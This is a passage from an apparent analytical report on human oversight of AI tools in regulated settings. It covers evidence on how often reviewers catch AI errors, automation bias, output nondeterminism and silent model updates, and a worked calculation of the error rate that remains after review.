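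| Reviewers | What they checked | Errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care doctors (Biro and colleagues) | AI drafts of replies to patients | Errors in 4 of 18 drafts | About 25–35% |
| 3 clinicians (Bedi and colleagues) | AI summaries, with the source documents | Omissions the AI had made | 50% |
| 4 radiology residents (Shen and colleagues) | Radiology reports | 64 planted in 100 reports | 52–53% |
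| 8 senior and attending radiologists (Shen and colleagues) | The same reports | The same errors | 69–94% |
| Attending radiologists and residents (Gertz and colleagues) | Radiology reports | Planted in 200 reports | 80% |
| Senior radiologists (Gertz and colleagues) | The same reports | The same errors | 89% |

Many of the errors planted in the radiology reports contradicted something else in the same report, so a careful reader could find them without seeing the scan. When the deviation tool misses a report, reviewers have no such contradiction to notice. The radiologists were also looking specifically for errors, whereas the primary care doctors were trying to answer patients.

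A detection rate also depends on what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had AI models verify suspected errors in notes written by AI scribes, tools that turn a consultation into a clinical note. Changing only the models' instructions raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. In the CARE study, two clinicians who independently marked omissions in the same documents also agreed substantially but not completely. A firm should therefore write down what counts as an error before it tests anyone, or it could change the result by changing the definition.

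### Doctors given wrong advice

A reviewer of a deviation's proposed risk class has a different task, judging the case after seeing the tool's answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this situation in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

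Three assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had received faulty advice. Doctors given correct advice averaged 84.9%, and those given faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group given correct advice and 76.1% in the group given faulty advice.

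These averages cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the adjusted fall in those cases was about 28 points. Looking at the advice was optional, and only about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read it may have been even larger.

The trial does not give a detection rate, because a doctor might notice the wrong recommendation and still reason poorly, or miss the error and lose only a few points. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the faulty advice was worse than no advice. But it shows that 20 hours of training and about 12 minutes per case were not enough to protect these doctors from the faulty advice. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that warnings about the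 likely accuracy of each answer raised scores by 7.6 points.

### Recommendations that discriminate

A tool's bias towards one group, like the misclassified deviations in Bhandari's case, may be visible only across many decisions. Green and Chen's 2019 experiment provided early evidence on whether people correct such errors. It studied pretrial risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. People recruited online made these predictions with an algorithm's help and did worse than the algorithm alone. They could not tell how accurate it was, and their responses to it produced higher risk estimates for Black defendants. Because the participants were not judges, courts could reasonably doubt that the result applied to judges.

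The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later ran a much larger experiment with professionals, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or loan twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a mental arithmetic test or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

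One group decided without AI. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. With the generic AI, the professionals' choices discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender difference but did not reduce bias by nationality.

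But even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A reviewer can apparently reject many recommendations and still be influenced by the bias in them. A high override rate does not show that a reviewer is finding errors, which is another weakness of Hennis's test.

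The professionals in the experiment saw a short profile of each applicant but could not ask for a reference or arrange an interview, which a real recruiter could do. In follow-up interviews, participants said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The strongest evidence of automation bias comes from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it. The figures should not be applied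 directly to a hospital, because the researchers wrote the suggestions and set the error rate.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently. Reviewers using the deviation tool are therefore most likely to defer to it when a summary omits an earlier report.

Fluent text may also hide errors, because readers often take good writing as a sign of care. This claim is often repeated, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias. A good test would give reviewers the same wrong statement in polished and in clumsy prose. Until someone runs one, a firm should treat fluency as a likely cause of missed errors, with an effect of unknown size.

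Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything learn to say "nothing there" sooner. The task was visual and the volunteers were not professionals, so the exact figures may not apply to documents.

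This could still matter a great deal, because tests of reviewers usually include many planted errors. Nearly a quarter of the drafts in the patient-message simulation were faulty, as were half of the reports in the emergency radiology test. Suppose 2% of the deviation tool's summaries are wrong and an investigator reads five a week. The investigator will see a wrong one about every ten weeks, and may catch a smaller share of them than in a test. Better models could lower the detection rate further by making errors rarer.

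Fatigue also reduces reviewers' accuracy, but probably by less than a wrong suggestion does. In Mackworth's 1948 experiments, people watching a pointer for occasional double jumps missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Krupinski and colleagues (2010) had 40 radiologists and residents look for fractures before and after a day's work. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, a small loss compared with the effect of a wrong suggestion in the mammography study.

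Some evidence also supports the Financial Stability Board's warning about loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

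### When review improves the result

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies is the broadest evidence on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Wilson and colleagues note that the losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two also produced gains when the AI alone was no better than people, but losses when it was better.

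Reviewers can lower accuracy by overruling correct answers. Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100 and its reviewer, working alone, would be right in 70. If the reviewer overrules 20 answers at random, about 72 of the remaining 80 will be right, along with about 14 of the reviewer's 20 replacements. The total falls from 90 to 86. Review helps only if the reviewer overrules mostly wrong answers, which requires some way to tell them from right ones.

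The "no decrease" clause in draft Annex 22 calls for a different comparison, with how well people did the job before. The meta-analysis was more favourable on that comparison, because combinations of people and AI generally outperformed people working alone. Later trials with language models have had mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes one trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone, and another in which decisions about patient care improved modestly.

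*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters' review reduced the gender bias in an AI's candidate recommendations. On a measure where higher is fairer, the recommended candidates scored at most 0.699, while the candidates recruiters went on to consider after reviewing the recommendations scored 0.791. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations and searched for themselves scored 0.813. Review improved the tool's output but didn't quite match the old process, so it would fail a "no decrease" test. The best results came when recruiters looked at the recommendations and then did their own search.

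Doctors have also corrected most of a machine's errors when they could see what it had read. Many electrocardiographs print a suggested diagnosis beside the heart trace. *Black Box Warning* describes an older study in which clinicians rejected about three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and accepted about a quarter. That is much better than most of the results for generated text, but the errors they accepted still did harm, because some patients received drugs they did not need.

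In these cases the reviewers knew the subject and had evidence that did not depend on the tool's answer. The recruiters could run their own search, the clinicians had the trace, and the radiologists could compare one part of a report with another. Expertise made a clear difference in the mammography study and in the emergency radiology test, where residents found barely half of the errors.

The evidence that time helps is weaker. Reviewers need some time to use a source, but the doctors in the Pakistani trial had over 12 minutes per case and the faulty advice still affected them. Having access, expertise and time together isn't enough either. The clinicians in the CARE study had the source, relevant training and as long as they needed, and one of them still found only a fifth of the omissions. None of these studies varied the three factors separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

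### Signed but unchecked

Lawyers have cited cases invented by AI tools in many court filings. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. One lawyer used ChatGPT for research and another signed the brief without checking it. Six of the decisions the brief cited did not exist, and the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in California, a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who used it in a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. The retired judge handling the dispute found the argument persuasive enough to look up the cases, and discovered the errors. The firms had to pay about $31,000.

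In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report, for about A$440,000, on the Australian government's system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a law academic at the University of Sydney, found that it contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to publications that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay part of its fee. The department that commissioned the report said that the recommendations had not changed.

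Rudge knew the colleague's field and had never heard of the book, which made him suspicious. Such independent knowledge helps a reviewer, but here it came from a reader outside the firm, after publication.

These cases show that qualified people sometimes sign work they have not checked. In the court cases, nobody had compared the citations with their sources, so these cases don't measure how many errors people find when they do check, and counting them as reviews with a detection rate of zero would be wrong.

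Even a complete list of court filings publicly known to contain invented citations could not give a detection rate, because it would leave out the errors that lawyers caught before filing. If the list had 1,000 filings, lawyers might have caught half of 2,000 faulty drafts or 99% of 100,000. The list would also leave out faulty filings that nobody noticed. Invented citations are more likely than most errors to be discovered, because an opposing lawyer has a reason to look them up. A wrong summary in a factory's deviation file has no opposing lawyer to check it, so the absence of scandals doesn't show that reviewers are catching such errors.

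The electrocardiogram study could measure how often clinicians caught errors because its authors counted both the wrong readings that clinicians corrected and those they accepted. AI scribes would allow a similar study on a much larger scale. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes from three scribes in use, and clinicians are supposed to read and sign every note. But *From authoring to editing* points out that published studies of these tools mostly measure time saved and the burden on doctors, and do not test whether doctors catch the errors. To find out, a hospital would have to keep each draft and compare its errors with those in the signed note.

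## When the tool cannot repeat its output

Like an AI scribe, the deviation tool may never produce the same output twice. If an investigator asks it for similar reports today and an inspector enters the same request next year, the second summary may be worded differently or list different reports. Human review addresses only some of the consequences.

### Why the same request gives different text

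A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it scores every word in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a word at random, a process called sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the top word. The software divides each score by the temperature, raises e to the power of each result, and scales the values to add up to 1. Suppose only two words are likely, "seal" with a score of 2 and "pump" with a score of 1. The model writes "seal" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 88% at 0.5. At 0, the software skips the draw and always takes the top word.

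Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate randomness from a model's output, "but not quite all of it", according to *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' language skills. Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not accept this setting.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

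Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why the order of addition differs between identical requests. A vendor's server processes several customers' requests together in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up its sums differently as the batch size changes, so the same request can get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight. This rarely matters unless two words are almost tied, in which case a tiny difference can put the other word first, and the model continues from that word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where an early difference can grow over a long chain of steps.

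A firm that freezes a language model and switches off sampling therefore does not yet have a deterministic model in the sense of draft Annex 22. It would also have to control how the server batches requests.

The model's input can also change, even when the investigator types the same words. The deviation tool adds passages from the archive, and the archive grows whenever someone closes a report. Some tools also write their own search queries. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a model that handled the same data fault three times and looked up earlier fixes each time. One query found nothing. The other two used slightly different wording and found an entry covering 50 earlier cases. All three runs ended in the same decision, so someone who saw only the decision would not have known that the search results differed.

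Vendors add their own instructions, which customers often cannot see. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool, Claude Code, limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days after adding it. Customers who connected their own software directly to the model were not affected. A firm that buys a finished application is exposed to more hidden changes than one that builds its own.

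### Silent updates and retired models

The vendor can also change the model itself. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) studied 189 endpoints, the connections through which vendors offer particular models. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months, recorded the probabilities of the first word of each reply, and looked for lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four of the vendors about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

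These shifts may have come from new hardware or software rather than a new model, and the method cannot show whether the answers got worse. The rate also varied widely between vendors, with no changes found across 19 OpenAI endpoints.

Vendors eventually stop offering a model, and may serve its replacement under the old name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One of these changes had a documented cause. Together AI had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice its size. It had announced this in its public change log, but a customer who did not read the log would have kept using the old name and getting the new model's answers.

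### How much outputs vary

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was harmless.

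Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on financial tasks in *LLM Output Drift*. They ran each model 16 times per condition, 480 runs in all, and counted outputs as identical only if every character matched. The table shows the share of identical outputs at a temperature of 0.

| Model | Questions about company filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
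| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The first task is the closest to the deviation tool, because the model answers from retrieved passages, and the two middle models varied most on it. Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, conclude that small models such as the company's Granite are uniquely suited to regulated work and that variation is inherent in very large ones. The second claim seems wrong, and the way a vendor runs a model can evidently matter more than the model's size. When Thinking Machines Lab changed the software that ran its model, which is almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B, all 1,000 texts came out identical.

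Outputs also vary more when people change the wording of a request. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that about 24% of one small commercial model's outputs were distinct when researchers repeated a request exactly at a temperature of 0, and 57% were distinct when they altered it slightly. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

None of these figures measures how often the content changed in a way that matters. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of the same program at a temperature of 0, and every version worked. The versions differed in things such as variable names and comments.

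Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* comes closer to measuring material change because it compares decisions. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases three times. Each model's decisions agreed across runs 94–95% of the time, but the full sequence of lookups behind them agreed only 45–52% of the time. A case whose decisions split two to one still counts as 67% agreement, so if all the splits were of this kind, 95% agreement would mean that about 15% of cases received more than one decision.

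### What the approved text settles

Once an investigator approves a summary and the firm files it, the text is fixed. An inspector can check it against the reports it cites without running the tool. Inspectors already judge human-written reports by their contents and do not ask investigators to produce the same text again.

This works only if the firm files the text of the summary. If the record contains a button that regenerates the summary, the inspector may read something that nobody approved. The inspector also needs to know which reports the archive held on the day of the search, because a summary from March cannot cite a deviation from June.

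### What it leaves open

Random variation does not by itself invalidate an earlier error rate. If the deviation tool gets 2% of summaries wrong, about 2% of next month's will be wrong too, although nobody can say which. An update is more serious because it can change the error rate. A firm that measured 2% in January has no direct evidence about an updated version it uses in June, and if the update was unannounced, the firm does not know it needs to measure again.

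The kind of error the tool makes can change even if the error rate does not. Suppose an early version sometimes invents report numbers, and investigators learn to look up every number. The vendor then adds a safeguard that makes the tool leave out any report it cannot match with confidence. The investigators keep looking up the numbers, which are now always correct, while the summaries omit reports they used to include. An instruction to keep answers under 100 words could have a similar effect. The firm would have to notice the new errors before it could requalify its reviewers for them.

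Investigators often try to reproduce a factory fault, but this may be impossible with a hosted model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that degraded its models' answers in August and September 2025. One affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another could let a prompt work once and fail the next time. Anthropic suspected that this second fault also affected Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there, even with the code, hardware and engineers, and reversed the change behind it as a precaution. A medicines firm has none of these resources, so its corrective action may have to concentrate on why the reviewer missed the error.

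Variation can also lead a firm to treat similar cases differently. Suppose two sites report the same drying fault in the same words, and a model proposes "high" risk for one and "medium" for the other. Each proposal comes with sensible reasons, and a different reviewer approves each. Neither reviewer has made an obvious mistake, but one site investigates thoroughly and the other does not. The same inconsistency would be unfair to loan applicants as well as inefficient. The process owner has to compare decisions across cases to find it.

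### Regenerating until the answer suits

When a tool's output varies, the person using it can choose among the answers. Suppose that for one deviation the model proposes "high" four times in five and "medium" once in five. An investigator who wants to avoid a long inquiry can ask again, and the chance of getting at least one "medium" in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the investigator approves that answer, the file shows that the tool proposed "medium" and a qualified person agreed.

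Medicines laboratories face the same temptation. If a tablet fails a test of its strength, an analyst could repeat the test until a result falls within the limits and report only that result. Inspectors call this "testing into compliance" and object to it because results vary a little from test to test, so a bad batch could eventually pass if it were tested enough times. Under GMP, the laboratory may not discard a failing result unless it finds a specific cause, such as a wrongly prepared solution. It sets the number of retests in advance and keeps all the results.

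Regenerating a summary differs from retesting a tablet, because a tablet has one true strength while a summary has many acceptable wordings. An investigator may have a good reason to regenerate a summary that stops mid-sentence or used the wrong file. Regenerating becomes a problem when the investigator chooses a summary for its conclusion. This can happen without dishonesty, since an investigator who already suspects the pump may find summaries that mention it more convincing. A firm can adopt the laboratory's rules by having the software save every attempt and asking the investigator to give a reason for each new one.

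Repeating a run is useful when the firm fixes the number of runs beforehand and shows the reviewer all of them. Khatchadourian and Franco recommend this for high-stakes decisions, which would go ahead only if the runs agree. When the runs disagree, the reviewer can see where to look harder, which partly makes up for the language model's lack of a confidence score. Agreement is weaker evidence since, as Khatchadourian points out, a tool may repeat a decision because it misses the same fact every time.

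### What a rerun can prove

Auditors often test a control by reperformance, repeating it to see whether they get the recorded result. Suppose material content, such as the list of cited reports, changes in 5% of the deviation tool's reruns. An auditor who reruns 60 filed summaries will find 3 mismatches on average, and has about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of finding none. The auditor should expect mismatches even if the investigators checked every summary perfectly. The auditor also cannot tell from a mismatch which version is wrong, and so has to test the review itself, for example by comparing filed summaries with their sources.

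A firm can use the same calculation to show that its tool is repeatable. If 60 reruns produce no material change, the firm can be about 95% confident that the true rate of material changes is below 5%. Each figure of 100% in the financial study comes from 16 reruns, which is much weaker evidence, because a tool with a 5% rate would produce no material change in 16 reruns about 44% of the time. The firm should rerun 60 different summaries, at both busy and quiet hours, rather than one summary 60 times. It also has to decide beforehand which changes are material.

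Consistency figures are hard to compare between tests that use different numbers of runs, because more runs reveal more disagreement. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of a tool that returns one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree in 73% of cases, but eight will all agree in only 43%. A vendor that advertises unanimous results should say how many runs it made.

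### Technical remedies and their costs

Saving the tool's inputs and outputs is the cheapest remedy, and any firm that relies on review needs it. The inputs include the investigator's question, the instructions and the retrieved passages. These records can sometimes reveal the cause of an error without a rerun. For example, if the tool missed an earlier report, the saved passages show whether the search failed to find it or the model left it out. The firm should save what its software actually sent. In Khatchadourian's tests, the logs for the Claude models recorded a temperature of 0, but the software had never sent that setting, so the models ran at the vendor's default.

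A pinned version is one that the vendor offers under a fixed name and promises not to change. If the vendor keeps that promise, an earlier error rate stays relevant for longer. The firm can check cheaply whether the model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues search for very short prompts for which two possible first words are almost tied, so that the model gives sometimes one and sometimes the other, even at a temperature of 0. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of the words still appears. They put the average cost of hourly checks at $0.52 per endpoint per year, though they could find suitable prompts for only 78% of the endpoints they tried. When a word stops appearing, the firm knows that it should test again, but not what changed or whether the change matters. This partly answers Drapeau's complaint that firms cannot apply change control to changes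 they cannot see.

If a firm runs the model on its own servers, the vendor can't change or retire it. But the firm has to pay for the hardware and staff, and can choose only among models whose weights are available. It also has to treat a new graphics processor as a possible change to the tool, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of processors can alter a model's responses.

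Deterministic inference removes the effect of batching by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. *GYROval* (2026), a study of the cultural values in models' answers, puts the loss of capacity at roughly 33% and notes that vendors' hosted endpoints don't guarantee determinism. A firm that runs its own model can use the open-source version described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

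| Remedy | What it restores | What can still vary or fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved inputs and outputs | Proof of what the tool received and wrote | A rerun may still differ | Storage and protection of confidential text |
| Pinned version | An error rate that stays relevant | Sampling, rounding, and the version's eventual retirement | New tests when the version ends |
| Self-hosted weights | Control over updates and retirement | Sampling, rounding and changes of hardware | Equipment, staff and a narrower choice of models |
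| Deterministic inference | Identical text from identical input on the same system | Anything that changes the input or the model | Slower processing |

An exact rerun years later requires the saved inputs, the same weights, the same hardware and software, and deterministic inference. The firm probably doesn't need all this for the deviation tool, since it can check the approved summary against the archive. Saved inputs, a pinned version and regular checks for changes would address most of the risk. Exact repetition matters more to a bank that has to show why it refused a particular applicant.

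### Repeatable and wrong

A tool that answers "no similar events" to every question is perfectly repeatable, but it is wrong whenever similar events exist. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, in several versions, five times each at a temperature of 0. Consistency averaged about 0.87, on a scale where 1 means the same answer every time, but only 52.5% of the answers were correct. Adding an irrelevant passage to a problem lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points and left consistency essentially unchanged, so a firm that monitored only consistency would not have detected the drop.

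The same experiment shows why deterministic software would not guarantee that a firm treats similar cases the same way. Such software gives the same output for the same input, but two investigators rarely describe a fault in the same words. One may mention an unrelated alarm, and that detail could change the output.

The developer of SmartGuideline, the clinical tool in MHRA's case study, had taken measures to make its answers to identical questions consistent, but the tool still withheld answers it should have given. Switching off sampling by setting the temperature to 0 can even hide a model's uncertainty from the reviewer. If a model outputs "no similar events" in 55% of random draws and names an earlier report in the other 45%, a temperature of 0 could produce the first answer nearly every time. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, concludes that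 repeatability and accuracy have to be measured separately.

Repeatability guarantees little, and regulators also accept variable work from people, so a firm might argue that its tool does not need to be repeatable. This is a sound argument against requiring identical text.

A firm still needs stable performance. GMP accepts variation that the firm has measured, but measurements of a language model apply only to the version the firm tested. An experienced investigator's performance does not usually change overnight, and when a new investigator arrives, the firm knows and trains them first. A silent update can replace the model at every site at once, under the same name and without the firm's knowledge.

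People also differ from one another, so a second investigator may notice what the first one missed. When every site uses the same model, the same mistakes can recur at every site. The comparison with people is therefore a reason not to require identical wording from the tool each time, but the firm still has to know which version produced each output and how often that version is wrong.

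## Working out whether the reviewed process is good enough

A firm that knows how often its tool is wrong, and how often its reviewers notice, can estimate how many errors remain after review. It can then compare that figure with the error rate of people doing the same work by hand. The calculation is short, but firms often lack the numbers for it, especially the error rate for manual work.

### The remaining error rate

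The estimate needs four numbers:

- *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong before review.
- *d* is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices.
- *c* is the share of noticed errors that the reviewer corrects properly.
- *f* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer makes wrong.

An error disappears only if the reviewer both notices it and corrects it properly, so a share 1 − *dc* of the wrong outputs stays wrong. The reviewer also spoils a few outputs that were right. Together these give:

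remaining error rate = *e*(1 − *dc*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the deviation tool writes 1,000 summaries, with *e* = 8%, *d* = 60%, *c* = 95% and *f* = 1%. (All the values in this example are illustrative.) The tool gets 80 summaries wrong. The reviewer notices 48 of them and properly corrects about 46, which leaves about 34. The reviewer also introduces errors into about 9 of the 920 correct summaries. After review, about 44 summaries, or 4.4%, are wrong. If investigators who search the archive by hand get 3% wrong, the firm has made its process worse, even though the review cut the number of errors by nearly half.

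The detection rate would have to reach about 78% to bring the remaining error rate down to 3%. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

| Change to the example | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| *d* rises from 60% to 78% | 3.0% |
| *c* rises from 95% to 100% | 4.1% |
| *f* falls from 1% to 0 | 3.4% |
| *f* rises from 1% to 2% | 5.3% |
| *e* falls from 8% to 4% | 2.7% |

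People easily forget *f* because they think of reviewers as removing errors rather than introducing them. If *f* is 2%, reviewers need a detection rate of 90% to reach 3%. If *f* is 3%, even reviewers who notice every error can't reach it. *f* matters more as tools improve. With the other values unchanged, reviewers spoil more summaries than they repair once the tool's own error rate falls below about 1.7%.

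The result also depends on what the firm counts as an error. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which doctors assessed 356 AI-drafted notes and found omissions in 18% of them, but errors that risked serious harm in only 5.3%. Using these figures as *e* in the formula, with the other example values, gives remaining error rates of 8.6% and 3.2% respectively. The comparison is valid only if the firm uses the same definition of an error for the tool, the reviewer and the work done by hand.

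### What a test of 60 errors can prove

Suppose the firm trains its reviewers and then tests them with 60 seeded errors. They find 45, or 75%, slightly below the 78% they need. The 95% interval for that result runs from roughly 63% to 84% (Wilson method). Those detection rates would leave error rates of about 4.1% and 2.5% respectively, so the process could be clearly worse than working by hand or somewhat better.

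The reviewers would have to find at least 54 of the 60 seeded errors for the lower end of the interval to exceed 78%. Even if their true detection rate were 85%, the firm would need about 250 seeded errors to have a four-in-five chance of showing that the rate exceeds 78%.

PIC/S's draft Annex 22 calls for test data, including any subgroups, to be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence", but gives no number. Each subgroup contains fewer errors than the full set, so its interval is wider. If the 60 errors come from three factories and the reviewers find 15 of the 20 from one of them, the interval for the share they catch at that factory runs from about 53% to 89%.

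These intervals are also too narrow if reviewers differ, as the three clinicians in the CARE study did. Sixty errors shared among three people provide less information about reviewers in general than one error for each of 60 people. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, simulated a study of 16 workers who differed in how much a tool helped them. Intervals that treated every task as independent should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but did so only 88% of the time.

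A firm could instead audit finished summaries. As with the tool's reruns, a clean result sets only an upper limit on the error rate. If 300 summaries contain no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit after *n* clean outputs is about 3/*n*. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, notes that although a second AI model agreed with the first on all 40 items it checked, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 7%.

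Audits of finished work need very large samples to show that one low rate is lower than another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4.4% and 3%, the firm would have to audit about 2,850 reviewed summaries and the same number of manual searches. Testing with seeded errors is more efficient because every test item contains something to find, but the results are valid only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones. CIOMS similarly warns that when developers add extra examples of a rare event to test sets for drug safety AI models, they may leave out the ones that are hardest to recognise, which makes detection look better than it is.

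### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

Multiplying two reviewers' miss rates gives the share of errors that both miss only if their misses are independent. If each misses a share *m* and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is *m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*). If each misses 25% of errors, both miss about 6% when their misses are independent, but about 14% when *r* = 0.4.

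The errors that two reviewers miss are likely to be somewhat correlated, because a subtle error is hard for anyone to catch. Two investigators at the same firm also have the same training and read the same fluent text. If the second investigator can see the first one's signature, the second may check less carefully.

Hospitals have long experience of this problem because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study in which a second check reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines given, a fall of less than a third. A systematic review, cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the comparative studies did not establish whether the nurses had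 checked independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* notes that practice ranges from independent verification to "primed" confirmation, so two signatures on a record may reflect only one real check.

A second reader can still help a great deal. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* reports that radiologists in a UK lung cancer screening trial detected 77.5% of nodules when reading alone and 90.8% when they also had a trained radiographer's findings, but false positives rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per case.

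A similar side effect could cancel the benefit of a second reviewer in the deviation example. One reviewer with a 75% detection rate leaves 3.2% of summaries wrong. Adding a second reviewer, whose misses correlate with the first's at 0.4, raises the combined detection rate to 86%. But if the second reviewer also introduces errors into 1% of correct summaries, 3.3% of summaries end up wrong, slightly more than with one reviewer. The firm could prevent this by having the two reviewers resolve each proposed change together by checking the source reports.

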